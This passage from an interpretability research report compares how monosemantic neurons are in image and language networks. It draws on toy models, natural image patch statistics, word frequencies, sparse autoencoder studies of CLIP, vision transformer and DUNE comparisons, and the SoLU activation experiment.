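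Even smaller networks can have mixed neurons. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), two of the four first-layer neurons in a trained two-input classifier depended on both inputs. Whether these neurons are polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature, because a neuron that mixes two inputs may be responding to a single feature, their sum.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that training can produce monosemantic or polysemantic neurons with nearly the same loss. They randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Each feature had a density of 1/64, so eight were active on average. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were tested one at a time.

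With a low learning rate (the size of the steps in training), many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. With the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were mostly monosemantic. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably filter out interference. When Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of about −1, they got highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate. These networks still had around 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which made small linear adjustments to the output.

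On a version of the task that required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, so polysemantic neurons were a sign that training had settled on a worse solution. How monosemantic a layer is can therefore depend on details of training, many of which differ between image networks and language models.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, found that the structure of the data can encourage dedicated neurons. Their data came in 25 equally common clusters. One group of input numbers indicated the cluster, and each cluster had its own input number that determined the correct output. They trained networks with 4,096 neurons and counted a neuron as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely towards the input numbers relevant to one cluster. They then checked whether more than half of the neuron's squared activation came from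 that cluster.

With ReLU neurons, 16% of the active neurons were specialized, and 66% of those passed the check. Only about 10% of active neurons were therefore both specialized and monosemantic, even though the network had over 150 neurons per cluster. The clusters did have an effect, since random weights would have produced essentially no specialized neurons, but ample width was far from enough to make most neurons meet both criteria. In a network whose neurons multiply two numbers together, as in many recent language models, about 42% of active neurons met both. The activation function might therefore make neurons in recent language models more monosemantic than those in older image networks, which is the opposite of the difference this report tries to explain.

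### Whether density prevents accidental mixing

Several of these examples use conditions where mixing features does little harm. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, only one feature is present at a time, which is the extreme case of rare features. In the network with 16 inputs, confusing one true pair with another carries no penalty. The clusters in Abedsoltan and colleagues' data can't occur together.

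A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much less common, and perhaps disappear, if features were often present together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features seldom co-occur in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring. If the reader is right, feature density could do more than feature count to keep image channels monosemantic. Having few features removes the benefit of sharing neurons but doesn't separate features that have ended up on the same neuron by accident, whereas frequent co-occurrence makes sharing a disadvantage however it began.

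In Jermyn and colleagues' task, both mixed and clean solutions persisted at densities up to 1/8. Above that, the neurons became more polysemantic, because more than 64 features were active on average and the network received only 64 numbers. Higher density therefore doesn't always make neurons cleaner, particularly in a layer whose input already has features in superposition, as the token vectors entering a transformer MLP may.

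A more direct test would give a network a separate input for each feature, more neurons than features, and a task that requires telling the features apart. Researchers could train it from many random starting points at feature densities from 0.001 to 0.5 and count the neurons that stay mixed. If many stayed mixed even at a density of 0.1, roughly the fraction of the time that the best-studied curve detector is active, then low superposition pressure alone wouldn't explain why early convolutional channels are so readable.

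## Whether images have fewer and denser features than text

The density explanation assumes that images have fewer useful low-level features than text, and that each one occurs more often. Elhage and colleagues think that the most important thing to know about a real model is how importance and sparsity vary across its features, but they list estimating this as an open question. The available evidence comes from the statistics of photographs and text, and from the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in trained networks.

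### Common patterns in small image patches

Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, examined 3×3 patches from 4,167 photographs. They took 5,000 random patches from each photograph and kept the 1,000 with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million in all. *From loops to Klein bottles* points out that nearly uniform patches would dominate the statistics without such a filter.

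They then subtracted each patch's average log brightness and divided by its contrast, so that the same pattern in dim and bright light gave the same result. This turned the nine pixel values into a point on a seven-dimensional sphere. If all patterns were equally common, the points would cover the sphere evenly. Lee and colleagues divided the sphere into 17,520 cells and found that half of the patches fell into cells that together made up less than 6% of the sphere's volume. The most crowded cells contained patterns close to blurred edges.

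An ideal edge in such a patch has two parameters, its angle and its distance from the center, so the ideal edges form a two-dimensional surface within the sphere. About half of the patches lay within 26° of this surface, a region that makes up 9% of the sphere's volume. Close to the surface, the density of patches rose nearly sixfold each time the distance to the surface halved.

These results show that some patterns are much more common than others, but not that there are few patterns overall. A tolerance of 26° is generous, since no point on the sphere is more than about 60° from the surface. Lee and colleagues also measured how far the patches departed from an even spread and got 1.62 bits, about what they would get if the patches covered a third of the sphere evenly and left the rest empty. The other half of the high-contrast patches could include many uncommon patterns.

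*On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues, 2007) found that the densest patches form a two-dimensional surface with the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose twist leaves it with no inside or outside. The twist arises because turning a thin line by 180° gives the same line, while turning an edge by 180° swaps its light and dark sides. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* reports the same structure in 8×8 and 9×9 pixel patches, which are slightly larger than the 7×7 windows in InceptionV1's first layer.

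Sparse coding is a different method that learns similar patterns. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) expand on an algorithm they introduced a year earlier, which rebuilds patches of natural scenes as weighted sums of learned patterns and keeps as few patterns active at once as it can. The patterns it learned were small, oriented, and tuned to detail of a particular size, much like the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex, even though the algorithm was not designed to look for edges.

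Two very different methods find that the same patterns are common in small image patches, and the first layers of convolutional networks learn similar ones. The two methods don't give the same number of patterns, however. Olshausen and Field were especially interested in codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, and the researcher chooses how many patterns such a code has.

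### Counting edges at every angle

Edge features are hard to count because edges form a continuous family. An edge at 31° is barely different from one at 30°, and nothing in the data determines where one feature ends and the next begins.

Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. They kept the top 20% of patches by contrast, and half of these were near an ideal edge, so about 10% of all positions in their photographs contain a fairly clear edge. Suppose that edges are equally common at all angles (in fact, vertical and horizontal ones are more common) and ignore where in the patch the edge lies. The number of edge features and their density then depend on how finely one divides the circle:

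| Width of each division | Number of edge features | Density of each |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 1.25% |
| 10° | 36 | 0.28% |
| 1° | 360 | 0.03% |

The same photographs contain a few dense features or many rarer ones, depending on how finely the angles are divided into separate ranges. Real detectors, however, respond to overlapping ranges of angles. If every detector covered 90°, each would be active at about 2.5% of positions, whether there were eight detectors or 360. Finer spacing would then add features without making each one rarer.

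Counting dimensions gives yet another answer. If the brightness of a patch increases smoothly in one direction, two filters can measure the increase from left to right and from bottom to top. For a direction 30° above horizontal, their readings are in the ratio cos 30° to sin 30°, or about 0.87 to 0.5. The two readings determine any other direction as well, so two dimensions can represent hundreds of "features", one for each direction, without loss. Sharp edges also vary in position, so they need a few more dimensions.

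This matters for superposition, which by definition involves more features than dimensions. Lee and colleagues note that the space of patches has many more high-density directions than dimensions. By a strict count, therefore, even a simple edge code is in superposition. But the interference does little harm, because confusing a 30° edge with a 40° one is a much smaller error than confusing a cat with a car.

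The continuity comes partly from the camera, which averages the light within each pixel and so blurs edges. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis on 790,000 patches from laser scans, in which each pixel records a distance, usually to the nearest surface. These patches formed separate clusters around patterns with only two values, such as a corner or a single dot. There are 510 such patterns, or 50 ignoring rotation, reflection and which value is higher. Counting features would make more sense for these scans than for photographs.

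Text also has some continuous features, such as formality, but words and names are mostly discrete. Nothing is halfway between "social security" and "social media", for example. The claim that images have fewer features than text therefore compares a count that depends on how finely continuous features are divided with one that mostly doesn't. A more defensible claim is that the common patterns in small image patches vary in only a few ways, while text has a great many separate items to distinguish.

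### Common and rare words

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, according to which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the word of rank $r$ makes up a share

$$p(r) = \frac{1}{12.1\,r}$$

of the text, where 12.1 is the sum of $1/r$ over all 100,000 ranks. The 100th most common word then accounts for about 830 words in every million, and the 50,000th for fewer than two. Real text departs from the law somewhat, particularly among the rarest words, but the range is realistic.

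A language model can't predict text well without learning the rare words. Under the same law, the 99,000 words below rank 1,000 have an average density of four in a million, but together they make up 38% of the text. Training sets are also large enough for a model to learn them, since a billion words of text would contain the 50,000th most common word about 1,650 times.

The possible features of text also include people's names, which extend the list well beyond the words in any dictionary. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Many such features would rarely be active. For example, the researchers' own names appear in fewer than one token in a million.

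Text also has very common features, such as nouns, capital letters and the ends of sentences, so comparing an edge with an obscure name compares one of the most common visual features with one of the rarest text features. Whether the rare features are worth representing matters more. In text they usually are, because an unfamiliar name can determine the next words. Small image patches also have rare patterns, but many of these may be noise or texture that makes little difference to what the image shows. This seems likely, but patch statistics can't establish it because they measure how common a pattern is, not how useful it is to a network.

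### Why researchers call image codes sparse

Researchers describe codes made of edges as sparse, which may seem to conflict with the claim that edges are dense. Elhage and colleagues also use images to argue that features are sparse, since most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, no curve and no dog's head.

"Sparse" is a relative term. Almost every pixel differs at least slightly from the average brightness, so a code made of pixels has a density near 100%. A code made of edges at various angles is sparser, because most of its entries are at or near zero. A name that makes up one token in a million is much sparser still. Curve detector 379 in InceptionV1 is active in 11% of cases, so it is far sparser than a pixel but about 110,000 times as dense as the name.

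Both descriptions are therefore correct. In the toy absolute-value network, almost all neurons were monosemantic when features were active 10% of the time, and all were highly polysemantic when features were active 0.1% of the time. An edge or curve detector that is active a few percent of the time falls between these densities, while most names and phrases are far below 0.1%.

### Active latents in vision and language models

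These densities describe patterns that people chose to look for. SAEs can estimate how many features a trained network has active at once without anyone naming the features first. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used them to compare vision with language in *Prisma*. They trained SAEs on CLIP-B/32, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. It cuts each image into 49 patches of 32×32 pixels and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each patch. An extra position, the CLS token, gradually builds up a summary of the whole image. Each SAE had 49,152 latents, 64 times the length of the vectors.

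About 500 or more latents were active at a typical patch. Joseph and colleagues cite earlier SAEs with 12 to 74 active latents per token for GPT-2 Small, a language model whose vectors also have 768 numbers. Average latent density is the number of active latents divided by the dictionary size, so 500 out of 49,152 gives about 1%. The GPT-2 figures would give 0.02% to 0.15% with a dictionary of the same size. SAEs for DINO, a vision model trained without captions, had roughly 500 to 1,100 active latents per position, so the high count isn't limited to CLIP.

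The density explanation predicts this difference. Joseph and colleagues suggest that visual input may be denser than language and lack its long tail of rare items. But they also suggest that the difference could come from patch size, the special role of the CLS token, or the use of training methods developed for language models, and they don't settle which explanation is right.

Their detailed results give good reason for caution. The table below shows SAEs for several of CLIP's layers, which are numbered from 0 to 11. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the SAE reproduces, and a latent is alive if it is ever active on the test data.

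| Position and layer | Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, layer 9 | activity penalty | 855 | 99% | 85% |
| Patches, layer 10 | activity penalty | 89 | 72% | 100% |
| Patches, layer 11 | activity penalty | 829 | 99% | 56% |
| CLS, layer 2 | activity penalty | 712 | 96% | 2.5% |
| CLS, layer 11 | activity penalty | 386 | 65% | 100% |
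| CLS, layer 11 | fixed at 64 | 64 | 84% | 98% |

Layer 10 appears to have about a tenth as many features per patch as the layers on either side. The network probably doesn't compress its features so drastically for a single layer. The SAE for layer 10 had a penalty on latent activity over 300 times as strong as the other SAEs' penalties, which reduced the number of active latents but made the reconstruction much less accurate.

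The type of SAE matters too. For the CLS token in layer 11, an SAE that always uses 64 latents reproduced more of the activations than one that used 386, and 64 is within the range for GPT-2. But Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents still had some polysemantic latents, so these limits may be too strict for images.

Some of the counts of active latents are too high to be plausible counts of features. In layer 3, SAEs trained on patches and CLS tokens together averaged 2,054 active latents per position. The vector at each position has only 768 numbers, so an exact reconstruction never needs more than 768 latents, and the extra ones must be partly redundant. An SAE for another image encoder had 122,631 active latents for a single CLS token, although researchers had used it successfully to control an image generator's output.

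### Dead latents and dictionary size

Including latents that never activate can greatly lower the estimated density. In layer 2, the SAE for the CLS token had 712 active latents out of 49,152, a density of 1.4%. But only about 1,250 latents (2.5%) were alive, and their average density was 57%. This is probably because the CLS token starts out identical for every image and has picked up little information by layer 2.

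An average also hides how density varies among the living latents. If 500 latents are active at each patch, 400 of them might be active almost everywhere, and the other 100 might come from tens of thousands of rare ones. The vision model would then have a long tail of rare features after all. Testing for this would require the frequency of each latent, not just the average.

Dictionary size causes a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes SAEs for a larger CLIP model, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. The SAEs had a fixed number of active latents, about 20, but their dictionaries ranged from 1,024 to 65,536 latents. Average density therefore fell from 2% to 0.03% with the same network and the same images.

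The same applies to text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. In larger SAEs, one latent often split into several more specific ones, which they call feature splitting. An SAE can divide features more or less finely, just as the circle of edges can be divided into more or fewer parts, so the number of latents and their density depend on the SAE as well as the network.

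The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE can find. Joseph and colleagues trained once on each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labeled photographs, which gives about 64 million positions. A feature with a density of one in a million would occur only about 64 times in that data, compared with 8,000 times in the 8 billion data points Bricken and colleagues used. An SAE trained on so few images could easily miss rare visual features, which would make images seem to have denser features than they do.

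### Patches and tokens as units

A patch is also a much larger share of an image than a token is of a full text input. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once, about 20 times the number of patches in CLIP-B/32. Joseph and colleagues point out that dividing the 500 active latents by 20 gives 25, which is well within the range for GPT-2, so the total number of active latents is about the same for a whole image as for a full passage of text.

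Superposition depends on how many features are active in the same vector, which this adjustment does not measure. If 500 features really are active in one patch's vector of 768 numbers, the network has to separate all 500, however many other patches there are.

Patch size does matter in another way, because a 32×32-pixel patch has about 21 times the area of the 7×7 windows in InceptionV1's first layer and can contain many more patterns at once. Smaller patches would probably have fewer active features each, so the CLIP result can't be applied directly to early convolutional layers, where channels are most readable. Gorton applied SAEs to those layers, but to find hidden features, not to compare their density with that of text.

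The SAE measurements differ in the direction that the density explanation predicts, but changing the settings or units can have as large an effect as the difference between images and text. Patch statistics are better evidence for the early layers, since they don't depend on a dictionary size or activity penalty. They suggest that edges are far more common than most words, even when one divides edges finely. With 1° divisions, each edge feature in the calculation above is still almost 300 times as common as a name that makes up one token in a million.

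### Objects, logos and faces

None of this applies to the contents of larger image regions. There are vast numbers of species, products, buildings, logos and individual faces, and most photographs show very few of them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently general vision model might benefit from representing every species and manufactured object it could encounter, which would require more features than any model has neurons.

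Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make the same assumption in a theory of how networks represent images. They describe an image by a list of zeros and ones, in which a one at position 42 might mean that an elephant is present. Each image contains only a small subset of all possible objects, so nearly every entry is zero. The list probably has many more entries than any layer of the network has neurons. They say the theory applies equally well to language.

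At this level, images probably have features as numerous and rare as those of text. A particular company's logo, for example, is the visual counterpart of a name. The claim that images have fewer and denser features is plausible for edges, lines and simple textures, but it can support the density explanation in later convolutional layers only if there is a further reason why those layers would not represent most objects.

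### What the training task requires

The training task could provide such a reason. Training doesn't push a network to represent a logo that is no use for its task, and Klindt and colleagues likewise assume that every item on their list matters for the task. Most of the classifiers in this report learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are dog breeds, so a floppy-ear detector is useful, as Elhage and colleagues note. A detector for one company's logo or one person's face usually doesn't help with this task.

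The dataset also excludes most rare objects. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs. If an object covers 50 of the 196 positions in a photograph, its class appears at about 0.026% of all positions, roughly the frequency of the 320th most common word under Zipf's law. Most words are rarer than any class, though details within the photographs can be as rare as those words.

An image label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits of information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so 196 tokens carry up to about 3,060. The true figure is much lower because text is partly predictable, but a language model still has to predict every token, and nearly any fact about the text can help with one of those predictions.

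Bricken and colleagues give an example of how the task can make a neuron polysemantic. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

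Now suppose the data stay the same but the task is only to say whether A is present. The neuron that responds to A alone gives a loss of zero, while the one that responds to A and B gives about 0.35. The simpler task makes the monosemantic neuron the better choice, even though B, C and D are as common as before.

An ImageNet classifier is somewhere between these two cases. It has to distinguish many more things than one neuron can, but it can ignore most of what people might notice in a photograph. The task doesn't strictly limit the number of useful features, because a network can use any number of clues to recognize a class, such as the fingers that helped a BagNet identify tench. The limit also matters less in early layers, since edges are useful for almost any visual task. In later layers, a 1,000-class task could keep the number of useful features well below the number of things that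 images contain. Brands and famous people are much more useful for a network to represent when it is trained on captions, so any advantage that later channels get from having fewer features to represent should shrink when captions replace class labels.

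## Cases that separate architecture from data

The early layers of InceptionV1 and the neurons of a language model differ in both architecture and data, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Transformers trained on images and convolutional networks trained on text can separate the two effects. In the table, "clean" means that most neurons respond to one feature, and "mixed" means that most respond to several. The table gives each explanation in its usual form, which treats weight sharing and small windows as specific to convolution.

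| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | Weight sharing: clean<br>Locality: clean, at least early on<br>Density: clean, at least early on | Weight sharing: clean<br>Locality: clean, at least early on<br>Density: mixed |
| **Transformer** | Weight sharing: mixed<br>Locality: mixed<br>Density: clean, at least early on | Weight sharing: mixed<br>Locality: mixed<br>Density: mixed |

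The predictions for weight sharing and locality need correcting. Transformer MLPs also share weights, so weight sharing should predict clean neurons in all four cells, which language models already contradict. Locality should predict mixed neurons for a convolution over text, because even short phrases vary greatly. After that correction, vision transformers are the most informative case because they are the only one for which locality and density make different predictions. Their attention can bring in information from the whole image from the first layer on.

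### What vision transformers represent

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. If that is right, it favors spatial locality over feature density as an explanation for monosemantic channels.

However, their main experiments cover only transformers, and the claim rests on three citations. One is a 2021 analysis of small attention-only language models, which have no MLP neurons. Another is "Toy Models of Superposition", whose remarks about real networks concern InceptionV1 and language models. The third describes SemanticLens, a tool that includes a polysemanticity score for units. Only the SemanticLens paper could plausibly contain the relevant measurement, so the claim is less well supported than it appears from the number of citations.

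Kim and colleagues asked people to rate neurons in vision transformers. For each layer, they drew 640 visualizations at random from raw neurons and SAE latents. Raters marked each one as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a latent. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same task. Both groups found the latents more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

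But the SAEs worked on the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, and the raw neurons were apparently the coordinates of that vector. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates could be uninterpretable even if every MLP neuron in the network were monosemantic.

The latents are more useful for showing which features the network has learned. In an early layer, Kim and colleagues found curve detectors that together cover every angle. They traced a detector for upper half-curves back to line detectors, and those back to color-contrast detectors. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors the same way. Since networks learn these features with or without convolution, the features seem to come from images and visual tasks. SAE latents can't show whether each feature gets its own neuron.

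One of the latents suggests that patches could increase the number of features. It detected L-shaped corners that lined up with the patch grid but missed those that straddled several patches. InceptionV1's first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, so every corner appears in nearly the same place in some window. In a transformer with 16-pixel patches, corners can fall at many places within a patch, so the model may need several detectors where a convolutional layer needs one.

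### A psychophysics test on nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared both architectures directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used the same kind of two-image test that Colin and colleagues later used, in which guessing is right 50% of the time. They tested 767 units from nine networks and showed each unit to 30 participants. After excluding careless participants, they had about 76,000 responses.

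All nine networks scored about 80% when the example images were photographs. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognize the pattern, they recognized it in about 60% of trials. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

The vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, but so did ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. If convolution itself made units readable, ConvNeXt should score as well as GoogLeNet. Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, describes ConvNeXt as combining ideas from ResNets and vision transformers. The lower scores could therefore come from something ConvNeXt and vision transformers share.

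GoogLeNet's first place could also be due to the choice of layers. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only from the last layer of each block in GoogLeNet, as earlier studies had done. They sampled from the MLP layers in the transformers, and from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks in the other convolutional networks. Some of these outputs may be harder to interpret than others in any network. The automated version of the test also ranked GoogLeNet first, but like the original, it used only extreme activations.

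The scores depend heavily on using images that produce extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captions, using new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, even though these images are still near the top of the range, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

They defend this as a fair test because each unit's activations form one smooth peak, with no separate bump of high values that might reflect a different behavior. This defense isn't strong, because two features that activate a unit to overlapping degrees would also produce one smooth peak. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect if channels had one main meaning and others at lower activation, like the neurons in Gemma, but fainter examples of a single feature would also lower accuracy. The harder test included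 no transformer, so it can't show whether MLP neurons in vision transformers get worse faster than convolutional channels do.

They also checked whether units that activate rarely are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation. This is weak evidence about feature density, because how often a unit activates depends on all of its features together, so a unit with ten rare features can activate as often as a unit with one common feature.

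### DUNE on vision models

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) offers a second comparison between the two architectures, almost as a by-product. Its method splits a mixed unit into cleaner subunits. It collects the unit's strongest activations and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups activations with similar contributions and creates one subunit per group.

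Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 2, 3 and 1. Dogs activate it mainly through the first input, violins mainly through the second, and the third contributes little to either. DUNE splits the unit into a dog subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a violin subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. The subunits' weights add up to the original ones, so their outputs always add up to the original output, and the network behaves exactly as before.

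To score a unit, Bağcı and colleagues choose the single concept that best explains it. A separate image model estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Because the image model is the same every time, one can at least roughly compare scores across networks:

| Network | Architecture | Original units | DUNE subunits |
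|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2-B | transformer | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2-L | transformer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| SigLIP2-B | transformer | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The convolutional network's original units score higher than those of any of these transformers, and splitting the convolutional units hardly helps. The closest match is between ConvNeXtV2-B and ViT-B/16, which were both trained on labels from the large version of ImageNet. This is some evidence that convolution makes units cleaner when the data are similar.

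This evidence isn't strong, because the table covers one late layer per network and a correlation of 0.18 is still low. SAE latents from the same ConvNeXt layer scored up to 0.33, so the layer contains features that its original units don't isolate. ConvNeXtV2 also had extra training in filling in hidden parts of images.

A different measure reverses the order. A unit's score is the similarity between the network's own activation vectors for the images that activate that unit most. The original ConvNeXt units score 10 out of 100, and those of the four transformers score between 30 and 36. But some networks give similar vectors to almost any two images, which raises the score of every unit, so the measure is useful for comparing units within one network but not for comparing networks.

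### DUNE on language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. This seems to be the comparison along the bottom row of the table, with the same architecture and different data. In one Gemma layer, the score for predicting a unit's activations from a written explanation rose from 1.5 to 8.3 out of 100 after splitting. The original units of DINOv2-B score about 10 on the corresponding vision measure, which might suggest that units in vision transformers are several times as readable as those in language models.

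That conclusion would be a mistake, because the language task may be harder than the vision task. In vision, an image model rates how strongly a concept is present in a whole image, and researchers fit a weight to match the unit's activations. In language, one model writes an explanation and another uses it to predict how strongly the unit activates across a passage.

The number of subunits isn't comparable between vision and language units either, because it depends on DUNE's settings, which were adjusted to match the dictionary sizes of the SAEs it was compared with. For the same layer of DINOv2-B, different settings gave averages of 4, 8 and 11 subunits per unit. DUNE split the vision units into about 8 subunits each on average and the language units into about 26, but this doesn't show that language units have three times as many meanings.

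Another language test gives a less encouraging result. A judge sees four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 20.3% of the time for the original Gemma units, 20.8% for the DUNE subunits and about 28% for SAE latents. When Bağcı and colleagues counted only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum, DUNE's score rose to 38%, so the strong activations of its subunits are much more coherent than the weak ones.

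More fundamentally, DUNE's vision and language scores can't be used to determine which kind of model is the one whose neurons are more monosemantic. DUNE's "neurons" in these transformers are the outputs of an MLP layer, after the second matrix. They go into the residual stream without first passing through a nonlinearity, so they have no privileged basis. The 3,072 neurons in the middle of each DINOv2-B MLP layer are DUNE's inputs, and the method doesn't measure how mixed they are. Its results do show that one technique can find cleaner parts in both kinds of model.

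### Convolutions trained on text

The top-right cell of the table includes the review classifiers that Jacovi and colleagues studied, in which a single filter often detected several families of phrases. This conflicts with the usual forms of the weight-sharing and locality explanations, which predict monosemantic filters here. But the result is inconclusive, because those networks had few filters and their task did little to require distinguishing one positive phrase from another.

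A better test would train a convolutional network with thousands of channels to predict the next token, combining a language model's data and task with a convolution's fixed window. If its early channels were as polysemantic as early MLP neurons in a transformer, that would show that small windows and shared weights aren't enough to make channels monosemantic. If they were much more monosemantic, that would be the best evidence yet for an effect of architecture.

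### Captions instead of class labels

Some versions of CLIP use a convolutional image network similar to a ResNet-50. Comparing them with a ResNet-50 classifier keeps the architecture nearly the same while changing the training task from choosing among 1,000 classes to matching images with captions.

An OpenAI team examined individual neurons in CLIP. According to Nanda's summary, one neuron responds to both pictures of Donald Trump and his supporters' "MAGA" hats, and others respond to Halloween, anime or Catholicism. Elhage and colleagues found similar neurons for famous people and geographic regions in language models. They suggest that matching images with text pushes CLIP to represent the kinds of features that language models need.

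The Trump neuron seems better described as representing one person and things associated with him than as polysemantic. Under a strict definition it would be polysemantic, since a face and a hat look nothing alike. But captions about Trump accompany both kinds of picture, so it is useful for the network to treat them alike, whereas there is no such benefit to treating cats and cars alike.

The density explanation predicts that the later layers of CLIP should be more mixed than those of an ordinary classifier, because captions make many more rare features useful. Zimmermann and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. In both the convolutional and the transformer version of CLIP, depth had a strong positive correlation with how readable units were. The correlation was much weaker when the same architectures were trained on ImageNet. They suggest that large training sets may help later layers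 but hurt early ones.

The test images all came from ImageNet, though, which might contain few good examples of a given politician or brand of shoes. A channel that responded to both could therefore look like a detector for something else. Repeating the test with the kind of images that CLIP trained on would be useful. CLIP also trained on 400 million images, while the classifiers trained on about one million, so the amount and variety of data changed along with the task.

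Changing the data and task shifted readability between layers in the same direction for both architectures. No architectural change in the study had as clear an effect.

### Changing only the activation function

Elhage and colleagues kept the data and almost all of the architecture fixed and changed the activation function. Modern transformers often use GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. They call the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

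$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer with four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) produce outputs of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but the outputs are only 0.5 each. A feature spread evenly over all four neurons therefore loses three-quarters of its strength, which creates an incentive to put important features on single neurons.

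"Softmax Linear Units" compares language models trained with and without the SoLU activation function, at sizes from 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. With an extra LayerNorm step, each SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model whose size was within 5% of its own.

They then rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, five of which used SoLU. The raters were some of the researchers, but they saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically looked at 20 text snippets on which it was highly active and had one to two minutes to decide. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

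SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in the models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons from each version of the 64-layer model, that is about 20 interpretable neurons against 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have had more sophisticated neurons, which are harder to understand in two minutes, or that something about training deep models weakened the effect.

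SoLU may not account for all of the gain. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Raters also differed. One accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons while the other two accepted about 40%, but all three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons. The apparent benefit therefore depends on how strict the rater is about weak activations.

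### Features that SoLU may hide

The extra LayerNorm divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation. If SoLU has shrunk the vector because its features were spread over many neurons, LayerNorm scales it back up. The softmax's denominator cancels out, so the model behaves exactly as if each neuron had the activation function $x e^x$ followed by LayerNorm. The competition between neurons therefore changes the activations that researchers inspect without changing what the model computes.

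A layer could therefore contain clean, strong features on single neurons and many other features spread thinly across its neurons. The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are faint. One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

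They have since become more pessimistic about their measure. Strong activations show whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is very active, but the researchers no longer expect this to predict how it behaves the rest of the time, especially in a network designed to make strong activations clean. In their later work with SAEs, they therefore look at the whole activation range.

Even with these caveats, the experiment matters for comparing images and text. With the same data and nearly the same performance, a change not covered by any of the three explanations moved the share of apparently readable neurons by 25 points. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, while many of the language models in such comparisons use GeLU or gated functions. The activation function alone could account for part of the difference in readability, but the size and direction of its effect are unknown.

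### Residual streams, attention, objectives and width

Nanda also notes that InceptionV1, unlike language models, takes continuous inputs, has no attention heads or residual stream, and classifies its input rather than generating text. Any of these differences could matter even if the models' data were matched.
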